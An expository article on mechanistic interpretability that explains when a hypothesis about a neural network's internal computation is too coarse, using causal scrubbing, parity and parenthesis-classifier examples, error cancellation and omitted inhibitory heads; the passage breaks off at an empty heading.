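# How specific a mechanistic hypothesis about a neural network must be, and how to tell when it is too coarse

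## What a mechanistic hypothesis claims, and what makes one too coarse

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of the inner computations of neural networks, with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal steps of a network produce a behaviour and what each step computes. To test one, researchers usually alter the network's internals and check whether its behaviour changes, or stays the same, as the hypothesis predicts. A hypothesis can pass such a test because it is right or because it is so general that hardly any result would contradict it. To tell which, one needs to know how specific the hypothesis was.

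### A network as a graph

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, many activations come from attention heads, components that move information from some positions in a text to others. Researchers search activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this sentence is in French" or "a bracket is still open". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) allows a feature to be spread over many neurons instead of just one, for example as a direction in the space of activations.

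Each activation in a network depends on earlier ones, so one can draw the network as a graph whose nodes are computations and whose arrows show which results feed into which. No single graph is the correct one, and a graph with fewer nodes has to fit more of the computation into each. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes two extremes. In one, a single node contains the entire network. In the other, every neuron has its own node, perhaps a billion in total, and each node performs a primitive operation such as a dot product.

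### The three parts of a hypothesis

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a proposal by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for testing hypotheses by a fixed procedure, formally defines a hypothesis as having three parts. The model graph is the network written as a graph of computations, and it must give the same output as the network on every input in the dataset. The interpretation graph is a simpler graph of human-readable steps. The correspondence assigns each of those steps its own node in the model graph, and wherever one step feeds into another, an arrow must join the matching nodes.

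Suppose a network receives three numbers and has internal nodes A, B, C and D. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B does the same for the second number, and D computes whether at least one of them exceeds 3. The interpretation graph omits C and the third number, so the hypothesis also claims that they do not matter for the behaviour. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, an experimenter can replace A's activation on one input with its activation on the other without changing the behaviour. Replacing C's activation with its activation on any other input should also leave the behaviour unchanged. Each such replacement is called a resampling ablation, and causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by making every replacement it permits.

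The correspondence specifies where each step happens but not how the network encodes the result, so "true" at node A could be any pattern of numbers. Redwood Research tests only the weaker claim that inputs equivalent for the step are also equivalent for the node.

The same researchers studied a real example, a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They reduced it to a model graph of five computations. They proposed that two attention heads check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Another node held all the remaining terms. The reduction is drastic because the node for a head in the last layer also includes everything the two previous layers do to prepare its input.

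### Same output, different steps

The hypothesis "this part of the network sorts a list" is true of a network that runs quicksort and of one that runs mergesort. Quicksort picks one element, the pivot, moves smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other, and repeats this within each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves separately and then merges them. The two are extensionally equivalent, because they give the same output for every input, but intensionally different, because they use different steps. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), an evaluation of Redwood's method on small artificial graphs, uses this pair as an example. The distinction is trivial in theory, but the evaluators found that people forget it in practice whenever a function has one "obvious" implementation.

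*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) places algorithms at a level between programs, which are below them, and functions, which are above. Many programs implement the same algorithm, such as mergesort, and many algorithms compute the same function. A mechanistic hypothesis is normally meant to describe an algorithm. If its steps name only functions, it describes what those parts of the network compute but not how they compute it.

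*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that there is no all-purpose way to decide whether two procedures are the same algorithm. Quicksort, for example, can use the first element as its pivot, a random element, or the median of three, and most people would call all of these quicksort. The pivot could also be the median of five elements, of seven, and so on up to the whole list. Finding the median of the whole list is practically as hard as sorting it, and the procedure no longer looks much like quicksort, but no single step in the series makes the difference. Yanofsky offers a formal relation of sameness, though he concedes that whether two programs are essentially the same is a subjective decision. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich conclude that the answer depends on the purpose, since someone short of memory will distinguish two programs that a mathematician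 treats as one.

Likewise, a hypothesis about a network is too coarse when it is compatible with several mechanisms whose differences matter for the purpose at hand. Compatibility with more than one mechanism is not enough to make it too coarse, because nearly every hypothesis is compatible with more than one.

Transformers can differ in this way. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers from each procedure, and all 600 reached at least 96% accuracy. They then compared the models' representations using a score that is near 1 when two groups of models are indistinguishable by their representations and near 0 when they are always distinguishable. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures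 and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So the four sorting procedures differ from one another, but much less than any of them differs from counting, which fits the view that intensional difference comes in grades. These models were hand-coded, however, so they show only that such differences are possible in transformers.

### Why the domain matters

Two mechanisms are extensionally equivalent over some domain of inputs, which in practice is the test data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show what can happen outside that domain when models learn their mechanisms in training. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, which the models could do by one of two rules. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing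 parenthesis to come after its partner. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could reach perfect accuracy with either.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but wrong nesting. Many models accepted nearly all of these strings, as a model using the counting rule would, and many others rejected most. A third, smaller cluster classified them by the first symbol alone. These models cannot have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished model suppresses it only on familiar data.

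The hypothesis "this model checks whether the parentheses balance" fits every one of these networks on the training distribution. It is specific enough for someone who will only ever feed them strings from that distribution, but too coarse for someone who needs to know what happens on other strings, and no test restricted to the training distribution would reveal the problem. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns more generally that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

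### Ordering hypotheses by specificity

A hypothesis is more specific if it is compatible with fewer possible mechanisms. Nobody can list all possible mechanisms, so comparing hypotheses requires more concrete criteria. The appendix to Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* gives two but leaves a full definition of specificity out of scope.

One criterion for specificity is the number of steps a hypothesis claims. Suppose one interpretation graph computes a function in a single node and another computes the same function in three. The three-node graph is more specific because it specifies a role for each of three separate activations.

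The other criterion is the set of activation replacements that a hypothesis permits. One hypothesis is more specific than another if it permits every replacement the other does and at least one more. Each permitted replacement is a prediction that the network's behaviour will survive it, so a larger set gives more ways to show that the hypothesis is wrong. The appendix has an example with four activations hypothesised not to matter. An experimenter can replace all four with values from one other input, or take each value from a different input. Taking them from different inputs tests a more specific hypothesis, on which even the correlations among the four are irrelevant.

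The two criteria usually agree, since a new step brings new replacements with it. But extra steps make a hypothesis more specific only if they add something that could turn out false. In a comparison of several tests, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) describe an "explanation" with one node for every node of the network, each of which merely stores everything it receives. Judged by its number of steps, it is about as detailed as possible. Yet it predicts nothing, because it treats all the information in every node as mattering and so permits no replacements.

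Even where the criteria agree, they do not rank all hypotheses. A small network in Geiger and colleagues computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, with three units:

Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The output is ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃), where Y₃ is the sum of the two input numbers. Either Y₁ or Y₂ is zero and the other is the gap between the numbers, so the output is half the total of the sum and the gap, which is the larger number. One can make this account coarser by leaving out Y₃ and keeping Y₁ and Y₂ as separate steps, or by keeping Y₃ and merging Y₁ and Y₂ into a single step, "compute the gap". Both coarser accounts are more specific than "the network outputs the larger number" and less specific than the full description. But neither refines the other, because the first omits Y₃ and the second doesn't separate Y₁ from Y₂, so the accounts are only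 partially ordered by specificity.

Hypotheses can also be incomparable because they start from different model graphs. The same network has many equivalent graphs, and Redwood's researchers report that they have no general way to combine two hypotheses whose graphs cannot be spliced together. Frameworks also differ on what it means to leave out a node. For Redwood, it means that the node is unimportant and its activation can be replaced freely, so the omission makes the hypothesis stronger. Geiger and his co-authors treat an omitted node as still working as before but missing from the description, which makes the hypothesis vaguer.

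### Three kinds of coarseness

One step in a hypothesis can stand for a whole algorithm without specifying which one. The standard example is "This block sorts the list", which leaves open whether the block runs quicksort, mergesort or something else. Splitting the step and making a claim about each piece fixes this.

A hypothesis can claim that a variable carries more information than the network uses. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird is trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. If a network behaves like the bird, one hypothesis might be that some node carries the exact shade, and another that it carries only "red or not red". The first sounds more detailed, but it lets the experimenter exchange crimson only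 for crimson. The second also allows crimson to be exchanged for scarlet, so it can fail a test that the first does not permit. The first hypothesis is therefore improved by claiming that the node carries less information, although it is easy to assume the opposite.

A verbal label can cover too many inputs. For example, "text about animals" is too broad for a feature that is active only on the names of dog breeds. A narrower label fixes this without changing the graph. Researchers usually describe single neurons and features with verbal labels, and often score the labels by precision, which falls with false alarms, and recall, which falls with misses.

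### Faithfulness, completeness and side effects

Faithfulness is how accurately a hypothesis describes the computation the network actually performs, which Redwood calls the "real reasons" for its behaviour. It varies independently of specificity. If a network runs mergesort, "it sorts" is faithful but coarse, and "it runs quicksort" is more specific but false. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* treats accepting an unfaithful hypothesis as a worse failure for a test than accepting an unspecific one. That ranking is sensible for behaviour on the test set, but the parenthesis models show that on new inputs a true but coarse hypothesis can leave its user as badly informed as a false one would.

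Completeness is whether a hypothesis includes every mechanism that contributes to the behaviour. Jenner and colleagues consider a network that contains two copies of the same circuit and averages their results. An account of every neuron in one copy would be highly specific and faithful to what it covers, but incomplete. The literature does not always distinguish completeness from specificity. Redwood Research describes hypotheses that omit an inhibiting circuit or a correlation between activations as "not being specific enough". By the criterion of permitted replacements, "specific" is the wrong word. An omitted component counts as unimportant and therefore freely replaceable, so adding it to the hypothesis removes permitted replacements, which makes the hypothesis more complete but, in this sense, less specific.

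"Specific" is also commonly used to describe an intervention that changes only its target. Li and colleagues cite a well-known failure of this kind of specificity in genetics as a caution for interpretability. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Cells with a defective p53 response then survive the procedure more often, so experimenters unintentionally select for them. Such an edit is not specific because it has side effects, even if the hypothesis behind it was precise.

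## How a resampling test works, and why a hypothesis that says little passes it

Before Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in December 2022, researchers usually tested a mechanistic hypothesis by removing part of the network and measuring the effect on performance. Performance should fall if the removed part was important under the hypothesis, and hold up if it was unimportant. Researchers had to decide which removals made a fair test. *Causal Scrubbing* derives the whole experiment from the hypothesis by a fixed procedure, so researchers can't deliberately choose an easy test. But the procedure still produces an easy test when the hypothesis makes few claims.

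### The procedure

Researchers use causal scrubbing to explain an average over a dataset. Most often this is a model's average loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. Redwood's researchers store the correct label with each input and make the calculation of the loss the last node of the graph. The procedure starts at that node and works backwards:

1. Draw a random input from the dataset. This is the reference input.
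2. Go to the output node and find every node that feeds into it.
3. If the hypothesis matches one of these nodes to a step in the interpretation graph, draw a new input at random from all those on which the step has the same value as on the reference input. The node's activation has to represent this new input.
4. If the hypothesis treats one of these nodes as unimportant, take its activation on a completely random input.
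5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each matched node, with its new input as the reference input, until the search reaches the network's input.
6. Compute the output from the resulting mixture of activations. Do all of this for many reference inputs and compare the average loss with that of the unaltered network.

A single run can mix many inputs, because each path from input to output may get its own. The test of Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis classifier combined up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of them feeding into one attention head. In the worst case, the computation the test requires grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph, as a Redwood researcher confirms in the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing*.

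In step 4, unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input. Without this rule, the result would depend on how someone drew the graph. For example, an unimportant attention layer would receive one random input if it were drawn as a single node, but several if each head were drawn as a separate node.

Step 4 also replaces the node's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or the dataset average, which are two common alternatives. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* has an example in which both alternatives would support a false claim. Suppose a model has three modules and normally relies on the first two, but has learned in training to fall back on the third whenever the second is off. If an experimenter sets the second module to zero, the third takes over, performance hardly changes, and the second seems not to matter. If the experimenter instead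 gives the second module its activation on another input, the fallback stays inactive, the model uses the wrong information, and performance falls. Resampling therefore tests whether the behaviour depends on information the activation carries about the current input, not whether the network could do without the component.

Redwood reports the result as loss recovered, a scale on which the unaltered model scores 100% and the model's outputs paired with shuffled labels score 0%:

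loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The figure can exceed 100% or be negative, and according to the appendix it is not very meaningful as a fraction. A few months after publication, one of the researchers said that thinking they knew what the number meant had been a substantial mistake. A score near 100% would have inclined them to think an explanation was basically correct. With a middling score, they could not tell whether the explanation was mostly right but missing some minor factors, or basically wrong.

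### The hypothesis as a list of forbidden replacements

Redwood's researchers call a hypothesis an "intervention blacklist" because the test makes every replacement that the hypothesis does not rule out. As in the example of crimson and scarlet, a hypothesis that attributes more information to a node rules out more replacements, so the test has fewer chances to disrupt the behaviour.

Redwood made the test as aggressive as it could within the replacements the hypothesis allows. The appendix proves that the procedure mixes inputs as randomly as possible while keeping the distribution of what each step in the interpretation graph receives the same as in a normal run. But if the hypothesis forbids nearly all replacements, even the most random mixture it allows is hardly random, so the test is weak.

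In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of Redwood's researchers regrets having presented the method as a test. They would now describe it as a way to compute a strong prediction of the hypothesis, which one can then compare with the truth. On this view, false hypotheses sometimes pass because they can make true predictions. The researcher considers a clear failure much more informative, because they do not see how a hypothesis could be true if replacements it permits break the network's behaviour.

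### Four hypotheses about one network

A small example shows how much a pass can vary in value. The parity of four bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The operation "exclusive or", written ⊕, gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network computes parity with three nodes:

P = x₁ ⊕ x₂, Q = x₃ ⊕ x₄, R = P ⊕ Q

The dataset contains each of the 16 possible inputs once, and the network is right on all of them. For simplicity, the behaviour to explain is accuracy instead of loss. Half of the inputs have parity 1, so shuffled labels would give 50% accuracy on average.

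Under the hypothesis that every node carries the whole input, P, Q and R each represent all four bits. The procedure may then replace an activation only with its value on an input that has the same four bits. The only such input is the reference input itself, so no activation changes and accuracy stays at 100%.

**One node computes parity.** This hypothesis groups P, Q and R into a single node and matches it to the step "compute the parity". The procedure may replace the node's output with its output on any of the eight inputs that have the same parity. The network gives the same answer on all eight, so accuracy is again 100%.

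The hypothesis with the true pairing matches P to x₁ ⊕ x₂, Q to x₃ ⊕ x₄ and R to the parity. Suppose the reference input is 1011, which has parity 1. For R, the procedure draws another input with parity 1, say 0010, where x₁ ⊕ x₂ is 0 and x₃ ⊕ x₄ is 1. The procedure then takes P's activation from an input where x₁ ⊕ x₂ is 0, say 1101, and Q's from an input where x₃ ⊕ x₄ is 1, say 0101. P is 0 on the first and Q is 1 on the second, so R outputs 1, the right answer for 1011. Any other permitted draw would also give the right answer, so accuracy stays at 100%.

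The false pairing matches P to x₁ ⊕ x₃ and Q to x₂ ⊕ x₄. With the same reference input, 1011, and the same draw for R, 0010, the procedure might take P's activation from 1000 and Q's from 0101. The hypothesis allows this because x₁ ⊕ x₃ is 1 on both 0010 and 1000, and x₂ ⊕ x₄ is 0 on both 0010 and 0101. But P computes x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is 1 on 1000, and Q computes x₃ ⊕ x₄, which is 1 on 0101. R combines them into 0, when the correct answer is 1. Among inputs that share a value of x₁ ⊕ x₃, P is 0 on half and 1 on the other half, and Q is split the same way among inputs that share a value of x₂ ⊕ x₄. Accuracy therefore falls to 50%, the same as with shuffled labels.

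| Hypothesis | Inputs from which an activation may come | Accuracy after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Every node carries the whole input | 1 of 16, for each of three nodes | 100% |
| One node computes parity | 8 of 16, for one node | 100% |
| True pairing | 8 of 16, for each of three nodes | 100% |
| False pairing | 8 of 16, for each of three nodes | 50% |

The three perfect scores provide very different amounts of information. The first provides none about this network, because its test changes nothing and so cannot reduce performance. Any network, including an untrained one, would get the same score.

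The pass for "one node computes parity" shows that the network's answer depends only on the parity of the input, which an ordinary accuracy test had already shown. Every network that is right on all 16 inputs would pass, whether it pairs the bits differently, counts the ones or has memorised the answers. The hypothesis passes only because it groups P and Q with R. If an analyst left P and Q in the graph as separate nodes and matched neither to a step, that would amount to claiming they don't matter. The procedure would then fill both with values from a random input, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

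Of the four, only the true pairing gives information about the inside of the network when it passes. Its pass shows that P's activation is interchangeable between inputs with the same x₁ ⊕ x₂, and Q's between inputs with the same x₃ ⊕ x₄. It doesn't show how P computes or encodes its result. P could subtract one bit from the other and drop the sign, or add them and check whether the sum is 1. The hypothesis "P indicates whether the first two bits are equal" would also have passed, because it sorts the inputs into the same two groups.

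The false pairing fails even though its formula is correct, since (x₁ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₄) is also the parity of the four bits. Causal scrubbing can therefore reject a false account of the steps even when the account gives the right output for every input. It can here because the hypothesis specifies intermediate results and assigns them to particular nodes. The two pairings permit equally many replacements, so they are equally specific by that count, which a later proposal expresses in bits. The test distinguishes them because they differ in faithfulness.

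### Hypotheses that forbid every replacement

The hypothesis that every node carries the whole input can be applied to a network of any size. Jenner and colleagues describe this as the pass-through hypothesis. It always passes causal scrubbing because it permits no replacements. Interchange interventions can reject it because they also make replacements that should change the output.

The pass-through hypothesis also shows that "knowing nothing" about a network is ambiguous. A reader who summarised the method in the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing* equated it with the hypothesis that everything matters, which allows no replacements and scores 100%. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* suggests that someone with no idea could propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, which allows all replacements and scores 0%. The first hypothesis is cautious, while the second is a bold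 claim that is usually false, but neither reflects any understanding of the network. A high score is therefore evidence of understanding only if the hypothesis allowed replacements that could have lowered the score.

Nobody is likely to propose the pass-through hypothesis in earnest, but an ordinary hypothesis can accidentally pass for the same reason if no other input in the dataset fits it, since the procedure can draw only on those inputs. Redwood's researchers imagine a hypothesis that a node depends on a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text in a large web collection fits this description, so the procedure has nothing to exchange it with. The hypothesis therefore passes, even though it is precise and makes a clear prediction about other texts of this kind. The researchers note that one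 could solve this by constructing suitable inputs instead of searching the dataset for them.

Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. Suppose a node is hypothesized to represent the proportion of a long text that is in capital letters. Two texts with proportions of 0.0312 and 0.0313 ought to be interchangeable for most purposes, but causal scrubbing does not allow the exchange because the values are not exactly equal. If very few texts share the same exact proportion, almost no replacements are possible. *Causal Scrubbing* acknowledges an inconsistency, since the method requires exact equality for replacements while its users accept hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately. Redwood has experimented with a more general version in which a hypothesis assigns probabilities to exchanges, which allows near matches, but several conceptual problems with it remain open.

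### Rewriting the network as a lookup table

An analyst can also avoid the test by changing the graph instead of the claims about its nodes. Redwood's researchers may rewrite the network's graph before a test in any way that leaves the output unchanged on every input in the dataset. Many of these rewrites are useful. If one component's result goes to two places, an analyst can duplicate the node and match each copy to a different step. If a feature supposedly occupies one direction in an activation, the analyst can split the activation into the part along that direction and the rest, and claim that only the first part matters. The five-node graph of the parenthesis classifier also depended on a rewrite that expressed the input to the final classification as a sum with a separate term for each attention head.

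The same freedom allows rewrites that remove the mechanism altogether. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* points out that one can always replace the network with a lookup table of the correct result for every input in the dataset. For the parity network, the table would have 16 rows. If the model performs perfectly, an even simpler rewrite is a function that always returns zero. This function has the same output as the entire graph, because the graph includes the calculation of the loss and a perfect model has a loss of zero on every input.

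Both rewrites can lead to a perfect score. The lookup table is specific only about outputs. It gives an exact value for each input, but someone who had never looked inside the network could write those values down. The table fits every network that gives those outputs on the dataset, so if we judge coarseness by how many mechanisms a hypothesis is compatible with, it is as coarse as a hypothesis can be while still getting the behaviour right.

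According to the appendix, causal scrubbing is meant only to check that a given interpretation is faithful, not to guarantee that it is mechanistic. This is reasonable when a person reads the hypothesis and can see that it is a lookup table. It is less reassuring when a program searches a large space of hypotheses for those that score best, which is another use Redwood proposes. The score does not favour a mechanism over a lookup table, so whoever sets up the search has to exclude lookup tables in some other way.

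Excluding rewrites would not be a good solution, because many legitimate hypotheses need them. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier and longer account of the method, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues say that allowing rewrites looks harmless but is one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. They attribute false passes in general to the fact that many contradictory hypotheses can match the same observations, which no refinement of the scoring rule would change.

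### Experiments on artificial graphs

In a trained network nobody knows the true mechanism for certain, so it is hard to tell whether a test has given the right verdict. The evaluators behind *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, published in March 2023, therefore used small artificial graphs that they had written themselves. They began with a graph that adds four digits, a to d, in a fixed order:

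((a + b) + c) + d

They then wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the four digits in this formula. All 24 give the correct total for every input, so only their claims about the intermediate sums could be wrong. The evaluators tested each hypothesis with 10,000 resamplings and measured the average squared error. For comparison, shuffled labels gave an error of 68.2.

The true order and the order that swaps a and b both had an error of zero. Other changes to the order produced a larger error, which grew with the number of additions that were wrong in the hypothesis. Under a hypothesis that the first node adds c and d, the procedure replaces the node's activation with one from any input with the same c + d. But the node actually holds a + b, which may be quite different on that input, and the final total is then wrong.

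This is good evidence that the score can track how wrong a hypothesis is. But all 24 hypotheses have the same three additions and the same amount of detail, so the experiment could not show whether the score also responds to a lack of detail. The only exchange that did not change the score was swapping a and b in the first node, because a + b and b + a always give the same sum. This hints that the score may not respond to a lack of detail.

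In another experiment, the evaluators tested a hypothesis that leaves out detail. They wrote a graph that takes two numbers from 1 to 9, a and b, and determines whether 1/a is less than 1/b. The hypothesis treated the whole calculation as a single step, "a is greater than b". The two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, but the hypothesis omits the reciprocals that the graph computes. It still had an average error of 0, the same as the true account, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. Random pairing of answers and labels gives a mismatch in about half of all cases, so the test could not have favoured the hypothesis more strongly.

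The evaluators call this hypothesis "incorrect" in quotation marks because it is true as a claim about the whole calculation. It misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the network compares the two numbers directly, and that reader could make wrong predictions about new inputs. As a commenter on the study noticed, a > b and 1/a < 1/b are equivalent only when a and b have the same sign. If a is 2 and b is −1, then a is greater than b, but 1/a is not less than 1/b. The test data contained no negative numbers, so the hypothesis could get a perfect score despite this difference.

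The study also found hypotheses that pass even though they get the network's outputs wrong, because errors on some inputs cancel out improvements on others. The reciprocal example does not depend on cancellation, because the scrubbed graph gives the right answer on every input. That hypothesis would still pass under a stricter comparison of outputs.

### Splitting a node to restore the test

The evaluators summed up this result by saying that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish extensionally equivalent hypotheses. A Redwood researcher replied that this is true of each node but not of the whole graph. A hypothesis that spreads the steps of quicksort over several nodes should fail the test if the network runs mergesort. The evaluators agreed that this was what they had meant.

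Another commenter thought researchers could solve the problem by always recording which nodes or layers each claim covers, since a claim about a group of nodes is only a claim about the information that leaves the group. The evaluators agreed with this too. They said they did not regard the limit as a failure of causal scrubbing, because a more specific hypothesis can remove it, but that people easily overlook it in practice. Someone who reads "a is greater than b" will naturally picture a direct comparison, and a perfect score seems to confirm that picture.

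The parity network supports the reply. If the hypothesis has a single node for parity, the test cannot distinguish the two pairings. Once the hypothesis assigns the intermediate results to P and Q, one pairing scores 100% and the other 50%. But this leaves open how P computes x₁ ⊕ x₂, and finding out would require splitting P further. Each split moves the limit down a level, and the limit disappears only when every node performs an operation so simple that no alternative is worth considering.

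How much splitting helps also depends on the data. *Causal Scrubbing* notes that the test cannot separate two features that always occur together in the dataset, because both permit the same replacements. Suppose the dataset for the parity network contains only the eight inputs in which x₂ and x₃ are equal. Then x₁ ⊕ x₂ always equals x₁ ⊕ x₃, and x₃ ⊕ x₄ always equals x₂ ⊕ x₄. The false pairing now scores 100%, even though it is already split into three steps.

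More detail can still help in this case. We could add to the false pairing the claim that P uses only x₁ and x₃. The procedure would then give P a value of x₂ from a random input, independently of the other bits. Because P really uses x₂, accuracy would fall to 50% again. The test can create combinations of bits that never occur in the dataset, but only if the hypothesis is detailed enough to let it mix inputs.

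The reciprocal example needs a different kind of detail. Suppose the hypothesis has three steps instead of one, where one node holds a, another holds b, and a third checks whether a is greater than b. In the network, the first two nodes hold 1/a and 1/b. Splitting the hypothesis does not help, because two inputs have the same a exactly when they have the same 1/a. The false hypothesis and the true one therefore permit the same replacements for these nodes, and both still have an error of zero.

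The hypothesis can separate them only if it specifies how the node encodes its value. One of Redwood's rewrites allows this by letting an analyst write an activation as a predicted value plus a remainder, and claim that the remainder is unimportant. If the prediction for the first node is 1/a, the remainder is always zero and replacing it does no harm. If the prediction is a, the remainder is 1/a − a, which varies from input to input. The procedure replaces it with the remainder from another input, and the comparison then goes wrong for many pairs of numbers. The test can therefore detect the reciprocals, but only once someone makes a claim about the encoding.

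## When leaving out detail raises the score

The hypothesis "a is greater than b" left out the reciprocals, but the scrubbed graph still gave the right answer on every input. The failure is more serious when scrubbing changes the answers but the average score stays the same or improves. The score then supports a hypothesis that is false or omits part of the mechanism. This can happen because ignoring a dependency inside a network sometimes helps its performance, as the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* acknowledges.

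### Errors that cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a minimal example in which the inputs are the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, all equally common, and the correct label is the exclusive or of the two bits. The model returns the first bit. It is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, so its average error is 0.5. The hypothesis is that the model returns the second bit.

Under this hypothesis, the procedure may replace any input with one that has the same second bit, which makes the first bit random and the model's output a coin flip. The expected error rises from 0 to 0.5 on 00 and 10 and falls from 1 to 0.5 on 01 and 11, so the average stays at 0.5. The evaluators measured 0.51 and attributed the difference to sampling.

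They count this as 100% loss recovered. But shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero, and one could object that the model had no performance to explain. Their other example avoids the problem. The input is an array of integers in which the last is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the rest are digits from 0 to 9. The correct label is the sum. The model computes the sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number, which allows the procedure to replace it at random:

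| Last number before and after | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |
| No change | 50% | 2 |

Changing 1 to −1 lowers the sum by 2, which happens to correct the offset, while changing −1 to 1 doubles the error. The average loss is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as the unaltered model's. Shuffling the labels gives a loss of 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers exactly 100% of the loss.

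Cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, since a perfect model cannot improve on any input. Without the offset, the original error would be 0 and the scrubbed error would average 1, so the hypothesis would fail. The evaluators therefore advise caution with models that do poorly on the task. Redwood's parenthesis classifier has a loss of 0.0003, so almost no cancellation is possible. Much more is possible in a language model predicting ordinary text, because no model can predict every next word correctly.

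The result also depends on the error measure. With squared error, the offset model would have a loss of 4 before scrubbing and 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 afterwards, so the test would have revealed the mistake. Squaring does not help with the bit pairs, because every error there is 0 or 1.

### Omitted inhibition

A network may use a heuristic that works on most inputs but fails on some, along with components that inhibit it. On inputs where the heuristic works, those components only make the answer worse. If the dataset contains mostly such inputs, a hypothesis that leaves out the inhibition will overstate what the heuristic contributes.

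*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports inhibition of this kind in the language model GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands a drink to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. It averaged 3.56 across the sentences. Some attention heads, called Name Mover Heads, copy the right name to the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads also attend to names but lower those names' scores. Replacing the direct contribution of either negative head with its value on a sentence with other names raised the logit difference.

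Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* (2023), which analyses one of the two heads, offers a similar theory that extra confidence lowers the loss only slightly when the model is right but raises it by more when the model is wrong. If only two names are possible, for example, raising the probability of one from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by about 0.01 if that name is correct, but raises it by about 0.69 if the other name is. The benefit of hedging is hard to see on a dataset of easy sentences.

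The full circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads. With the rest of the model fixed at average values, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 away from the model's. They also tried a smaller circuit without the negative heads or the backup heads, which take over if the main Name Mover Heads stop working. Its logit difference was 0.1 away, so the less complete account looked more accurate. Removing the negative heads' inhibition may not explain the whole improvement, since the backup heads were missing too. But the smaller circuit was clearly incomplete, because when the researchers removed further heads from both it and the model, the model kept much more of its performance.

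An omission like this can hide others. Suppose that copying adds 5 to the logit difference, a separate mechanism adds 2, and an inhibiting component subtracts 2, for a total of 5. Testing the hypothesis that only copying matters means replacing the other two contributions with values from another sentence, where they concern other names and so don't affect this logit difference. The total is still 5, so the score is perfect even though the hypothesis misses two of the three mechanisms. *Causal Scrubbing* warns that someone who overestimates the heuristic may stop looking for the other components.

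Some measures of circuits even reward the omission. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals, namely finding components that help and finding components with any effect. They start from a common ratio:

f = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (model's score − empty circuit's score)

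If f is 1, the circuit performs exactly as well as the model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages f over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) averages the gap between f and 1, and 0 is best. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the highest CPR for the model Gemma-2 2B was 3.20. This means that, on average across sizes, circuits made from helpful components recovered more than three times the full model's advantage over an empty circuit. The same method had a CMD of 0.04 when it selected components by the size of their effect in either direction. The CPR of 3.20 therefore means that the method is good at finding helpful components, not that the circuits describe what the model does.

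### Omitted correlation

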